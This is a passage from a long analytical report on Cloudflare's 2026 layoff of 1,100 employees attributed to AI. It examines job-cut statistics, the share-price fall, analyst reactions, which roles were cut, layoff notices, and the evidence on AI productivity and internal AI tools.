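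Dorsey's remark shows that a company can attribute layoffs to AI when overhiring is at least part of the reason. It is weaker evidence about Cloudflare, which hired rapidly in 2024 and 2025, well after the pandemic boom, while its revenue grew even faster. Overhiring and AI could also both have contributed to the cuts at either company. A company with too many staff may put off a painful cut for years until new tools make it easier to manage with fewer people.

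### What the national count can tell us

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the most widely quoted count of US job cuts attributed to AI. The count for 2026 had reached 49,135 when Prince's article appeared in May. By the end of November it was 142,393, or 21% of all cuts announced that year, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. That is 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

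The share rose partly because other cuts fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own summary, put total cuts through November at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. More than half of that drop came from government, which had made huge cuts in 2025. Technology cuts rose 16% to 178,450.

The count records the reasons employers give and is not an independent measure of what caused each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, swings too large to reflect changes in what AI can do. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and some cover plans that span years. In November, for instance, Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

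Andy Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI as a reason for layoffs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This could mean that real adoption is spreading through the economy, or that a popular excuse is spreading.

The count can also be too low. Lichtenberg described a similar tally by economists at Goldman Sachs, who found 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That tally leaves out companies that replace workers with AI by freezing hiring, never advertising a vacancy or letting a team shrink as people leave.

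Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. This counters the more dramatic headlines, but it can't settle the argument about Cloudflare. The company's 1,100 job cuts would make up less than 3% of the AI-related cuts announced in May alone, and they would not show up in national employment figures even if AI had taken over every one of those jobs.

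## Investors' reaction and the fall in the share price

Cloudflare's shares closed at $256.79 on Thursday 7 May and at $196.13 on Friday 8 May, a fall of 23.6%. There were about 350 million shares, so the company's market value fell by roughly $21 billion, from about $90 billion to $69 billion. The fall almost exactly cancelled the year's gain.

Cloudflare's share price fell on Friday, 8 May, as CNBC's *Cloudflare stock sinks 24% after earnings as company cuts 1,100 employees* reported. The company had published its results after the New York Stock Exchange closed on Thursday, so that day's regular trading could not have reflected them. Some reports give the wrong day for the fall. The Next Web's *Cloudflare beat earnings, cut 1,100 jobs because AI agents do the work* (2026) put the results on Wednesday and the fall on Thursday, and Asuncion (2026), in *Cloudflare Is Cutting 1,100 Jobs to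 Build the Agentic Internet*, also dated the fall to Thursday, 7 May.

### The share price from May to November

The shares first fell in late trading, which involves far fewer buyers and sellers than the regular session. StockStory's *Cloudflare (NYSE:NET) Reports Bullish Q1 CY2026 But Stock Drops 12%* (2026) reported an early fall of 12%, which grew during the evening. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare beats on earnings* (2026) put the fall at more than 16% by 6:49 pm in New York, and Quartz reported 18% to 19%. The price recovered a little overnight, and MarketBeat (2026) gives Friday's opening price as $217.22, down 15%. The shares fell further that morning, to $196.43 at 12:32 pm, close to where they ended the day.

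| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with 7 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 May, close | $256.79 | |
| 8 May, close | $196.13 | −24% |
| 4 June, close | $268.64 | +5% |
| 10 June, close | about $224 | −13% |
| 3 August | $277.74 | +8% |
| 22 September, close | $353.00 | +37% |
| 5 November, close | $244.51 | −5% |
| 20 November, close | $274.96 | +7% |

The shares were above their pre-layoff price within four weeks, before Cloudflare published its next results. They then lost about a sixth of their value in four trading days, around the time of the company's investor day on 9 June. The June prices are calculated from the daily change on FinancialContent's *Cloudflare, Inc. Class A Common Stock (NYSE:NET) Stock Quote* (2026) and a percentage in MarketBeat's June report. *Cloudflare (NYSE:NET) Director Sells $36,939.42 in Stock* (Griffin, 2026) is the source for the August price, which is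 what a Cloudflare director received for some shares.

The shares jumped 18% after the second-quarter results in August, according to a SiliconANGLE headline. They peaked at $370.35 in the autumn, then fell by a third in the month before the third-quarter results. The last part of that fall came during a sell-off across technology shares. Ehsan (2026) noted in *Cloudflare Just Had Its “Best Quarter Ever” on the Day Tech Crashed* that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index lost nearly 10% in the week to 5 November, while Cloudflare lost 21%. StockStory's *Why are Cloudflare (NET) shares soaring today* (2026) attributed the sell-off to fears, unrelated to the layoff, that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would bring limits on AI data centres. Cloudflare's shares rose 12% the day after the third-quarter results. On 20 November they fell 9.5%, to $274.96, which was still 40% above the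 close on 8 May.

### A forecast close to what analysts expected

Most news reports blamed the fall in the share price on Cloudflare's second-quarter revenue forecast of $664 million to $665 million. Whether that forecast was disappointing depends on which average of analysts' forecasts it is compared with. MT Newswires' *Cloudflare Q1 Earnings, Revenue Rise; Plans Job Cuts* (2026) gave an average of $663.1 million from the data firm FactSet, which puts the middle of Cloudflare's range $1.4 million above the average. Stock News' *Cloudflare Shares Plunge After Earnings* used an average of $665.3 million from the data firm LSEG, which puts it $0.8 million below. SiliconANGLE's figure was about $666 million.

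The averages differ because data firms don't all collect forecasts from the same brokers or drop old forecasts at the same time. Suppose 18 analysts have an average forecast of $665.3 million, and two others still have old forecasts of $645 million. A firm that includes all 20 gets an average of $663.3 million, and a firm that leaves out the two old forecasts gets $665.3 million. That $2 million gap is larger than Cloudflare's supposed miss.

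The full-year forecast is better evidence of a disappointment, even though it was above the analysts' average. Cloudflare raised the middle of its range by $19 million, from $2.790 billion to $2.809 billion, but its first-quarter revenue had already beaten FactSet's average analyst estimate by $19 million. Measured against analysts' expectations, the increase therefore covered only the extra first-quarter revenue and added nothing for the other nine months.

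Companies often publish forecasts they expect to beat, and investors allow for this. Many probably hoped for more than the published averages, particularly after first-quarter results were 3% above them. The investment bank Oppenheimer thought Cloudflare was being cautious. According to MT Newswires' *Cloudflare Seen Benefiting From AI-Driven Demand, Oppenheimer Says* (2026), the bank pointed out that the forecast left out possible gains from new customer agreements and growing AI traffic. Second-quarter revenue was $696.1 million, nearly 5% above the forecast.

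### Why a small disappointment could matter

Before the results, Cloudflare's shares traded at about 199 times the profit per share that analysts expected over the next 12 months, according to the Reuters report *Cloudflare's slowing growth disappoints investors betting on AI boost* (Varghese, 2026). The ratio was about 96 for CrowdStrike and 50 for Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies. At an unchanged share price, Cloudflare's profit would have to grow eightfold to bring the ratio down to 25, which would take about eight years at 30% annual growth.

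A small change in the expected growth rate has a large effect over many years. Cloudflare's revenue grew 33.5% in the first quarter, and its forecast for the second implied growth of about 30%. If profit grew by 33.5% a year, it would be ten times as high after eight years, compared with eight times at 30%. An investor who switched from expecting the faster rate to expecting the slower one would value the shares about 19% lower, a drop equal to most of the fall on 8 May.

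This calculation probably overstates the effect of the forecast, because one quarter is a poor guide to the next eight years and the analysts' average estimates already implied growth of about 30%. But it does show why a price this high can easily fall.

The price had also risen very quickly, by 43% since the February results according to Varghese. Barchart reported that the shares had jumped 8.7% in the week of the layoff because DigitalOcean, another cloud company, reported good results. Moadel (2026) reported in *Piper Sandler Hikes Cloudflare Price Target to $250 Despite 15% After-Hours Drop* that James Fish, an analyst at Piper Sandler, was not surprised by the fall after such a run. Even after the fall, the shares were about 9% above their price at the time of the February results.

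Cloudflare's adjusted gross margin gave investors another reason to sell. It was a record low and, according to Stock News, missed expectations. Investors already knew of half the margin's fall over the year, but the other 2.1 percentage points were new. If investors expected Cloudflare eventually to keep 25 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit, a permanent loss of 2.1 cents would reduce that profit by about 8%. The reduction would be smaller if part of the fall came from moving existing costs from marketing into cost of revenue.

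### Did investors dislike the job cuts?

The cost of the layoff cannot explain the $21 billion fall, which is about 140 times the largest restructuring charge Cloudflare expected. Barclays also estimated that the cuts would save about $220 million by 2027, enough to add up to six percentage points to the operating margin, according to Investing.com's *Wolfe Research reiterates Peerperform on Cloudflare stock*. That is $200,000 for each job cut and more than the $160 million or so that the departing staff probably earned in base pay, but employing people also involves spending on benefits, bonuses, equipment and office space.

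The cuts could have lowered the share price only if investors thought they would damage growth, or took them as a sign that management expected the company's fast growth to slow. There is some support for both. Varghese reported that the investment bank Jefferies thought the layoff could hurt growth in the near term. SiliconANGLE suggested that investors saw a cautious forecast and a 20% staff cut together as a sign of slower growth.

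The Next Web attributed the fall to uncertainty about whether Cloudflare could change its business and keep growing after cutting a fifth of its staff, but it quoted no investor who had sold for this reason. It also contrasted the fall with Cloudflare's strong earnings, but didn't discuss the second-quarter forecast or the gross margin.

After the results, Wolfe Research, which was neutral on the shares, raised its estimates of Cloudflare's revenue growth to 29.6% for 2026 and 26.9% for 2027. Its analysts evidently didn't think the layoff would hurt sales much. Cloudflare also raised its forecast of adjusted profit for 2026 by about 7%, to between $1.19 and $1.20 a share.

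### What the analysts did

Analysts mostly kept their ratings, and several raised their price targets, which estimate the share price about a year ahead. Fish raised Piper Sandler's target from $222 to $250, though he called the quarter "perplexing". His concerns included the timing of the layoff, slower growth in contracted revenue and the gross margin, according to Investing.com's *Piper Sandler raises Cloudflare stock price target on developer wins*. Shyam Patil of Susquehanna kept his neutral rating and raised his target from $190 to $200. He called it a "fine quarter" with "more prudent guidance", as Moadel reported in *Cloudflare Just Hit the AI-First Reset Button* (2026). Options Analysis Suite's *NET Analyst Ratings* (2026) lists no downgrades between 8 and 11 May.

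Many analysts' price targets for Cloudflare were already below the market price before the shares lost a quarter of their value in a day, so keeping those targets afterwards was not necessarily a sign of confidence. MarketBeat's average target was $233.12, 9% below the share price on 7 May, even though 19 of 29 analysts rated the shares a buy. BTIG repeated its buy rating with a target of $243, which was also below the price before the results. An analyst with such a target could leave it unchanged and still have a reason to recommend the shares once they fell to $196.

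The targets rose sharply later in the year, as the lists on Google Finance's *Cloudflare Inc* (2026) show:

| Firm | After the May results | After the August results | Latest by 20 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppenheimer | $300 | $380 | $430 |
| Barclays | $250 | $355 | $400 |
| Piper Sandler | $250 | $333 | $337 |
| BTIG | $243 | $382 | $335 |
| Susquehanna | $200 | $300 | $300 |

On 22 September analysts' average price target was $349.80, almost the same as the share price of $353. Analysts had seen better results by then, but their targets tend to follow the price, so they are weak evidence of whether the market was right in May. John DiFucci of Guggenheim kept a sell rating, with a target of $160 in August and $190 in November. Wolfe Research, which was neutral in May, upgraded the shares to a buy on 6 November, according to Google Finance.

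### Why the price can't isolate the effect of the layoff

Economists often measure the effect of a piece of news with an event study. They take the change in a company's share price on the day, subtract the change they would expect given how the wider market moved, and attribute the rest to the news. This works well when there is only one piece of news. On 7 May investors learned about the revenue forecast, the gross margin and the layoff within minutes of each other, so this method can't separate their effects on the share price.

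Minute-by-minute prices would do little to separate investors' reaction to the layoff from their reaction to the results and forecasts, because Cloudflare's results release also mentioned the layoff. The forecasts also included the effects of the cuts. If managers lowered their revenue forecast because they expected the reorganisation to disrupt sales, part of the apparent reaction to the forecast was a reaction to the layoff.

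Shares in Akamai, a competitor that also runs a worldwide network of servers, rose about 20% on 8 May after it disclosed a seven-year, $1.8 billion contract with a leading AI developer, Moadel reported. Investors had therefore not turned against the whole industry that day. Some may have sold Cloudflare shares because Akamai had won business they had expected Cloudflare to get.

Shares in the payments company Block, by contrast, jumped by more than 20% in late trading in February after it announced a larger job cut than Cloudflare's. Block published its results the same afternoon, so its share price doesn't isolate the effect of the layoff either. Still, the two cases make it hard to argue that investors simply like or dislike job cuts that a company attributes to AI.

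Investors may have reacted differently to Block and Cloudflare because they valued the companies for different reasons. Block's shares had traded far below their 2021 peak for years, and a large cut in costs could raise its profits quickly. Cloudflare's shares cost 199 times expected profit, a price that made sense only if the company kept growing fast for many years. Savings of $220 million a year were worth much less to its shareholders than a few extra percentage points of growth.

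## Which jobs were cut, and how staff responded

Cloudflare has not published a full breakdown of the jobs it cut by role or country. Its executives described the cuts in general terms, and the employees who contradicted them mostly did so anonymously. The most reliable outside figure comes from California, where the company gave notice of 224 layoffs in San Francisco.

### What Cloudflare said about the roles

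Seifert told investors that the cuts reached every function and region but "hardly" touched account executives. Prince said that most of the people who left were measurers. The Decoder reported that Cloudflare consolidated and automated its finance department and merged its operations staff into one group, which supports the whole business and relies on AI for specialist knowledge.

Fortune (2026) reported that the cuts hit middle managers hardest, but managers can hardly have made up most of the 1,100 people cut. If Cloudflare had one manager for every eight employees, its staff of 5,500 included about 690 managers, and cutting half of them would account for less than a third of the job losses.

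Cloudflare gave no figures for recruiters or customer support staff. When Prince talked on the call about people who provide support, he meant anyone who works behind the coders and salespeople, a much wider group than customer support. Recruiting and customer support presumably both lost some people, since Seifert named account executives as the only real exception.

Cloudflare's long-term targets also hint at which departments it wanted to shrink. The slides for its June *Investor Day* (2026) show general and administrative costs falling from 10% of revenue in 2025 to a target of 3% to 5%, down from a previous target of 8% to 10%. Research and development, which includes most engineers, stays at about 16%. Because revenue is growing, the administrative target does not necessarily require further cuts. At the $5 billion of annual revenue that Cloudflare hopes to reach before the end of 2028,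 4% would be $200 million, slightly less than its administrative costs in 2025.

### Fewer support staff for each salesperson

Seifert's plan to change the number of support staff behind each account executive is the best-documented part of the reorganisation. At the investor day, Cloudflare showed an illustrative sales organisation before and after AI takes over some of the support work:

| | Before | With AI |
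| --- | --- | --- |
| Account executives | 30 | 40 |
| Business development representatives | 10 | 10 |
| Solution engineers | 20 | 13 |
| Revenue operations | 15 | 13 |
| Marketing | 30 | 20 |
| Total staff | 105 | 98 |
| Cost of staff | $18.3 million | $18.3 million |
| Annual value of contracts sold | $26.3 million | $35.4 million |

Business development representatives look for potential customers, and solution engineers work out how the product would fit a customer's systems. Revenue operations staff look after sales data, forecasts and tools. (The second column adds up to 96, not 98, because the example uses fractions of people and rounds each row.)

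The plan reduces support staff from 2.5 to 1.4 per account executive. With 30 account executives, the company would need about 43 support staff instead of 75, which would save $4.7 million. That money would pay for ten more account executives and about 15 people to support them. A company following this plan could cut many support jobs at once and add some back later as its sales force grows.

The example assumes that every account executive still sells $875,000 in contracts a year with far less help. If each sold about a quarter less, the larger team would bring in no more than the old one. New salespeople also usually need several months to learn the products and find customers.

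The table shows where Cloudflare expected AI to save the most work. Marketing and solution engineering each lose about a third of their staff in the example, which fits Prince's statement that he had cut marketing heavily. We can't use the table to work out how many people Cloudflare cut, because the company labelled the example as illustrative, and the slides cite an article by the investment firm Sorenson Capital as a source for the staffing model.

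Solution engineers are harder to place in Prince's scheme because they are technical staff who spend much of their time with customers. He could have counted them as builders, sellers or measurers, and his claim that most of the people who left were measurers depends partly on how he classified such jobs.

### Did software engineers lose their jobs?

At least some engineers appear to have lost their jobs. *Cloudflare to cut about 20% workforce* (2026) is a Hacker News discussion from the day of the announcement and the day after. In it, a pseudonymous systems engineer who worked on distributed systems and load balancing (spreading traffic across servers) wrote that they seemed to be affected and were looking for work. Another pseudonymous poster said that Prince was claiming to have laid off very few software engineers, but that the poster knew of "at least an entire team" that had gone.

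*Great colleagues but poor handling of layoffs* (2026), an anonymous review on the employer-rating site Glassdoor, went further. The reviewer, who gave their job as senior software engineer, wrote on 16 May that the company had hit many software teams hard, perhaps most of them, and that these teams had already been very short of staff. They also objected to Prince's claim that very few had gone.

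Prince and the two anonymous writers could all be partly right. Suppose Cloudflare had 1,900 engineers and cut 5% of them. Prince could fairly call that very few, but it would be 95 people, or about a dozen teams of eight. An employee who knew two or three of those teams would reasonably think engineering had suffered badly.

They may also have counted different people. A software team can include an engineering manager, a product manager, testers and people who keep the systems running, and Prince may have counted only those with "software engineer" in their job title. One pseudonymous Hacker News poster, an engineering manager who had apparently lost their job, wrote that they had been trying to hire more people because the team was so busy, and that the cuts on their team fell on "the people who make things run". Under Prince's definitions, this manager was probably a measurer, although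 they worked in engineering.

Forkast and The Next Web (2026) both reported that Cloudflare's engineering staff had grown by 45%. The Next Web mentioned this alongside the cut of a fifth of the workforce. Forkast wrote that engineering staff rose from 1,308 to 1,894 while the overall workforce shrank, but it gave no dates. That is an increase of 586 people, and Cloudflare's whole staff grew by only around 340 in the first quarter of 2026, mostly in sales. Unless the company hired hundreds of engineers in the spring, most of the growth must have happened before 2026. The growth supports Prince's claim that Cloudflare wanted more engineers, but it doesn't show how many left in May.

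### The layoff notice in San Francisco

The federal WARN Act and similar state laws often require American employers to warn the authorities and their staff before a large layoff. *Cloudflare Layoffs*, a page on LayoffCheck, which collects these notices, shows one dated 7 May for 224 permanent layoffs at Cloudflare's San Francisco address, 101 Townsend Street. The entry gives no job titles, so it can't settle the dispute about engineers.

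The 224 people in the notice make up about a fifth of all the job losses. Just over half of Cloudflare's employees worked in the United States, so if the cuts fell evenly across countries, between 550 and 600 US employees lost their jobs, and more than 300 of them are not in the notice. Yet LayoffTracker's *Cloudflare Inc layoffs in 2026* (2026), which also draws on state records, listed California as the only state with a filing.

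The lack of layoff notices from Texas and New York is probably due to differences in legal thresholds. California requires a notice when an employer with at least 75 people at a site lays off 50 or more of them within 30 days. Under the federal rule, which applies in Texas, a layoff of fewer than 500 people at one site requires notice only if it affects at least 50 people and a third of the site's staff. New York also uses a one-third test for layoffs of fewer than 250. Cloudflare could have cut a fifth of the staff at both its Austin and New York offices without having to file anything, so the lack of notices is not evidence that those offices had no layoffs.

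According to LayoffCheck, the San Francisco layoffs took effect on 15 May, eight days after the notice. California normally requires 60 days' notice. An employer that gives less generally owes its workers pay and benefits for the missing days, which here would be about seven and a half weeks. Cloudflare had promised base pay until the end of the year, so its package was worth far more than the amount owed.

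### Offices abroad, consultation and legal claims

If the cuts fell evenly, about 500 of the people who left worked outside the United States. Cloudflare did not give separate figures for offices such as London, Lisbon, Munich and Singapore. The Glassdoor reviewer did not name an office. They may have worked in Britain, since they praised a pension with company contributions of up to 7%.

In some of these countries, Cloudflare could not legally dismiss a large group of people with one email. A British employer that plans at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must start consulting staff representatives at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or at least 45 days before if it plans 100 or more. If the London cuts met the threshold, the second email should have described the job losses there only as proposed.

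Cloudflare's executives did not mention unions or consultation on the investor call. The Hacker News posts and the Glassdoor review don't mention unions, consultation or lawsuits, though most date from the first two days, before anyone would have had time to bring a claim.

The severance package probably discouraged lawsuits in the United States. American employers usually ask departing staff to give up legal claims in return for severance, and anyone who refused would have lost nearly eight months' pay. If Cloudflare asked staff to do this, federal age discrimination law required it to give those aged 40 or over the job titles and ages of the people selected for layoff in their part of the company. A partial breakdown of the cuts by role may therefore exist in private documents.

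Prince's public explanation could matter more in other countries. HR Reporter mentioned a recent ruling by a Chinese court that employers cannot demote or dismiss staff solely to replace them with AI, though it did not connect the ruling to anyone at Cloudflare. Where such a rule applies, a dismissed employee could cite Prince's explanation of how he chooses whom to replace with AI. Most American workers have no such protection, because their employers can dismiss them for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory.

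### Reactions to the email and the severance

Readers on Hacker News generally liked the severance terms and disliked the announcement. One pseudonymous poster called the message heartless but the package "very, very nice". Another pointed out that many people at other companies had lost their jobs with no severance. These posters did not say they worked for Cloudflare, so their comments may not reflect what the laid-off staff thought of the terms.

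Several posters objected to the layoff announcement's title, "Building for the future". Cloudflare had announced its internship plan in September 2025 in a post titled "Help build the future", and its blog recommended that post at the end of the layoff announcement. One poster thought the interns would now look for permanent jobs elsewhere, or accept one at Cloudflare and worry about being laid off next.

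One poster asked why anyone should care that Prince had sent every offer letter himself if the company treated its staff like this. But the other ways of telling 1,100 people had drawbacks too. Individual meetings would have taken days, leaving everyone still waiting to wonder about their job.

The Glassdoor review contains a more serious complaint about how Cloudflare carried out the layoff. The reviewer said the company had cut some people by "accident" and had already asked them to come back, and that others lost their jobs while they were on call to deal with urgent faults. Prince had told investors that Cloudflare had a duty to be "world-class" in how it treated people.

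Nobody has confirmed the reviewer's account, but such mistakes are plausible when a few executives plan a layoff in secret and announce it within an hour. A team's manager would know who was on call that night, or that only one person understood a certain system. If Cloudflare kept these managers out of the selection to prevent leaks, it also excluded the people most likely to notice an error.

The same Glassdoor page has a four-star review from 8 May, the day after the announcement. The reviewer praised the work and colleagues, complained about stress and pressure to release new products, and did not mention the layoff. A Hacker News poster who said they had talked to Cloudflare engineers in recent months also described pressure to deliver features at the expense of quality. Some of the anger in May may therefore have predated the layoff, although three anonymous writers are too few to represent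 thousands of employees.

### Performance, and the word "measurers"

Cloudflare had reason to be careful about blaming performance. In January 2024 it dismissed a group of salespeople, about 40 according to LayoffCheck, for what it said was poor performance. One of them, Brittany Pietsch, recorded her dismissal call and posted it on TikTok and Instagram. When she asked why the company was letting her go, someone on the call said it was also assessing her colleagues in a "collective calibration", The Stack reported. Another salesperson wrote that she had received positive reviews and was closing deals when Cloudflare dismissed her in a 15-minute meeting.

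In May 2026 the founders took the opposite approach and said the cuts did not reflect anyone's work or talent. This helps people looking for a new job, because an employer who believes the statement has less reason to wonder why they left. Prince told investors that many companies were already writing to say they would gladly interview anyone from Cloudflare. The Hacker News discussion slightly supports this, where people from the software company Kong and from a start-up that makes AI tax software invited former Cloudflare staff to apply.

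The engineering manager on Hacker News rejected both performance and AI as explanations. "I refuse to believe it was about AI," they wrote, adding that writing code had never been their team's bottleneck. They had loved the job and hoped that Cloudflare would have to rehire. Their view deserves some weight because they knew the team's work, but it covers only one team, and they wrote it on the day they lost that team.

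On 7 May the founders thanked the departing staff for helping to build the company. Two weeks later, Prince wrote in the Wall Street Journal that most of them were measurers, whose work AI could do better. Both statements can be true, since a company can stop needing work that someone does very well. But the second is much less useful than the first to an auditor or a marketing manager looking for a new job.

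Forkast reported that critics found the label dehumanising, without naming them or saying whether any had worked at Cloudflare. It also objected that the law or regulators require some of these jobs, including internal audit and compliance. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but it sets no minimum number of auditors and allows companies to hire an outside firm to do the work. Cloudflare could therefore cut most of its audit staff and still comply, as long as somebody remained responsible for the audits.

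## Whether AI took over the work

When Cloudflare explained the layoff, it claimed that its staff use AI, that they produce more with it, and that AI can do the work of the people who left. The company has published good evidence that employees use AI, and some evidence that engineers produce more. The third claim matters most for the layoff, but Cloudflare has published very little about whether AI does the work of the auditors, marketers and managers the company cut.

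### What the usage figures measure

Prince did not say what unit the 600% rise in AI use referred to. A company can measure AI use in users, requests, dollars or tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If an engineer goes from asking a chatbot one question a day to running an agent that makes 50 requests to fix one bug, requests rise fiftyfold even if the engineer fixes no more bugs than before. The starting point was probably also low. Cloudflare's chief information officer, Sam Rhea, wrote in *How we’re rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS* that the company had been fairly cautious during 2025, using AI mainly for chat applications and some routine code.

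In April, Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia reported in *The AI engineering stack we built internally* that 93% of research and development staff used AI coding tools. On 7 May, Prince put the share at 97%. Across the company, 3,683 people used the tools, or 60% of about 6,100 employees. Seifert gave a headcount of 5,500 for the end of March, so the larger total may include contractors or interns. Thakur and colleagues gave the same number of users for the previous 30 days and for the ten weeks from 5 February, and did not say how often someone had to use the tools to count as a user.

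Coding tools had spread well beyond engineering before the layoff. Forkast reported that Cloudflare had about 1,900 engineers. If that was the size of research and development, about 1,900 of the tools' users worked in other departments, where they made up a little under half of the staff.

### How much more did engineers produce?

The best published measure of output is the number of merge requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. Thakur and colleagues report that the four-week average rose from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700, an increase of 55%. Hiring can explain little of this, because most of the first quarter's recruits worked in sales.

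A 55% rise is large but far below the "2, 10, even 100 times" that Prince described for some team members, though both could be true. If 6% of engineers became ten times as productive and nobody else changed, total output would rise by 54%. But if the typical engineer had doubled their output, this measure should have risen by much more than 55%.

Merge requests are also an imperfect measure, since fixing a typo counts as much as building a new product. AI tools may lead engineers to submit more and smaller changes. Some merge requests came from Cloudflare's own software, which wrote instruction files to help coding agents navigate roughly 3,900 repositories (separate collections of code) and opened a merge request for each new file. Spread over ten weeks, these would make up less than 5% of the total, but they could have inflated the count for a single busy week.

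Rhea wrote that AI let engineers work faster than the review process could handle, and that "anyone at Cloudflare could now write bad code, faster".

Prince's main figure for salespeople was nine straight quarters of year-on-year productivity growth. That growth began in early 2024, almost two years before he said AI reached a turning point. AI may have sped up the improvement, but Cloudflare would have to publish the size of each quarter's gain to show that.

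### What an AI code review does

Prince also told investors that AI agents reviewed 100% of the changes to production code, the code that runs Cloudflare's live services. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the process. When an engineer opens a merge request, software sorts it by size and by whether it affects security. Two agents review a small change, and seven or more review a large or sensitive one, each covering a different subject, such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates and doubtful complaints, posts one comment, and approves or blocks the change.

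From 10 March to 9 April the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, whereas engineers had often waited hours for a colleague's first response. The system probably saves a lot of time, but mostly for engineers, whom Prince said he wanted to keep.

Cloudflare's engineers wrote, "This isn't a replacement for human code review, at least not yet." They said the agents struggle to judge whether a change suits the overall design, whether it will break other systems, and whether it contains certain timing bugs. The 100% figure therefore means that an AI agent looked at every change, and does not imply that people stopped reviewing them.

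Engineers forced a change through against the system only 288 times that month, in 0.6% of merge requests. This is only weak evidence that the agents were right the rest of the time, because the system leans towards approval and an engineer who disagrees with a complaint can usually reply "won't fix", after which the agent treats it as closed.

Prince called the reviewing agents an "uncorrelated set of eyes". A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If an author and a reviewer each miss 10% of serious bugs and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the bugs get past both. If the reviewer misses half of the bugs the author missed, 5% do. Cloudflare's agents may be closer to the second case, because code and review may often come from the same family of models. The reviewers mostly run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and 91% of the requests from the company's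 coding tools went to models from those two companies and Google.

### How Cloudflare OS works

Cloudflare OS is the company's internal system for staff who want AI to do more than write code. An employee opens it in a browser and describes a task or picks a ready-made one, such as drafting a proposal for a customer. The system then works in roughly four steps:

1. An AI agent reads a "skill file", a set of shared instructions that colleagues have written for that kind of task, along with background on the company's terms and procedures.
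2. The agent fetches data through connectors to the company's other systems, such as its sales records. Most of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI tools to other software. The agent can see only what the employee is allowed to see.
3. A service called AI Gateway passes each request to a model. Administrators can send simple jobs, such as summarising email, to cheap models and save the frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, for hard work.
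4. The agent produces a document, a set of slides or a small application, which the employee can edit and share.

People did some of the early work behind the system. Rhea wrote that Cloudflare told employees to send tedious tasks to a "magic AI email bot", but a small team was secretly answering the messages with the help of AI tools. Over thousands of sessions, the team learned which tasks were most common and wrote skill files for them. Before that, Cloudflare had given staff outside engineering a friendlier version of the engineers' tools, and they had built many applications that nobody needed.

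In a later version, the agent can write a program once instead of repeating the task each time. Rhea used to download IT help desk data every morning and build charts by hand. In the first version, an agent did this work daily, using thousands of tokens. Now a program that an agent wrote produces the report without using a model, and Rhea uses AI only to draft replies to employees.

In this example, AI took over tracking and reporting, the work Prince assigned to measurers. But the chief information officer, who used to do that work, kept the job. AI freed up time for other work without eliminating a role.

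The timing of the rollout makes Cloudflare's account harder to accept. Jones and Carter wrote in *Cloudflare OS* that every employee got access to the first version in May 2026, the month of the layoff. Some had used it earlier, since Prince told investors on 7 May that employees "from HR to marketing" ran thousands of AI sessions a day. If that meant 3,000 sessions, it would be less than one a day for each of the roughly 3,600 people outside engineering. Cloudflare had pilots to learn from, but it can't have had many months of evidence about how the whole company worked with the system before it chose whom to cut.

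Prince and Rhea also describe AI's role differently. On the call, Prince said AI and agents were "core parts of our workforce". Under the company ground rules Rhea listed, AI is "a tool and toolmaker, not a team member", and people are responsible for what their agents produce. When someone leaves, their manager becomes responsible for their agents.

Cloudflare released the system's source code in August (InfoQ, 2026) and on 1 October opened a waiting list for a version it will run for customers (Cloudflare, 2026). The technical posts are therefore partly advertising, but they are more useful than most advertising because they include details a salesperson would leave out, such as the people behind the email bot.

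### Evidence on finance, marketing and management

The figure that comes closest to measuring replacement is Rhea's estimate that Cloudflare OS saved the sales team more than 10,000 hours in one month on tasks such as planning territories and creating proposals. At 160 hours per employee, that is the work of about 63 full-time employees, equal to about 6% of the 1,100 people who left. Support staff may have done some of these tasks before the layoff, which would fit Cloudflare's account.

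Rhea did not explain how the company calculated the estimate, and people often overestimate how much time a new tool saves them. Rhea also did not say whether salespeople or their former support staff used to do the work. If salespeople took on a task after the support staff left and then used AI to do it faster, they might report saving time even though they spent more time on the task than they did before the staff left.

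Cloudflare's technical posts contain no comparable figures for finance, legal or internal audit. Prince did not say how much faster the company now closes its books, or how many problems its AI audits find or miss. In late May, Cloudflare (2026) described Skipper, an AI agent that works on top of the company's central data platform. Such an agent could answer some questions that managers used to send to analysts, but it would not necessarily replace an analyst who decides which questions are worth asking.

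Cloudflare also seems to have had much of this work left to automate after the layoff. Its AI agents check code and designs against the Codex, a rulebook of the company's engineering standards. At least three months after the layoff, *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* reported that the security and compliance teams, among others, were only beginning to add their own standards. Prince had named compliance as measurers' work. Rhea wrote that many of the summer's interns had joined established teams to equip those teams with AI tools, which would have been less necessary if the tools had already been doing the jobs.

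The Anthropic study that Angelo cited only partly supports Prince's choice of jobs, since it found AI "theoretically capable" of most tasks in the jobs he kept as well as those he cut. "Theoretically capable" is also a weak standard, because it describes what a model could do with the right data, instructions and access, which a company may take months to set up. The share of tasks AI could do also doesn't translate directly into the share of jobs a company could cut. If AI could do 60% of the tasks of ten accountants, four accountants could handle the rest only if those tasks can be split from the others and nobody has to check the AI's work. If checking takes a third as long as doing the tasks by hand, the company needs six accountants.

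### Did Cloudflare become more reliable?

Prince made one forecast that outsiders can partly check. On 7 May he told investors that the industry was "about to see a massive uptick in reliability", because AI agents could compare every change with ten years of past incidents.

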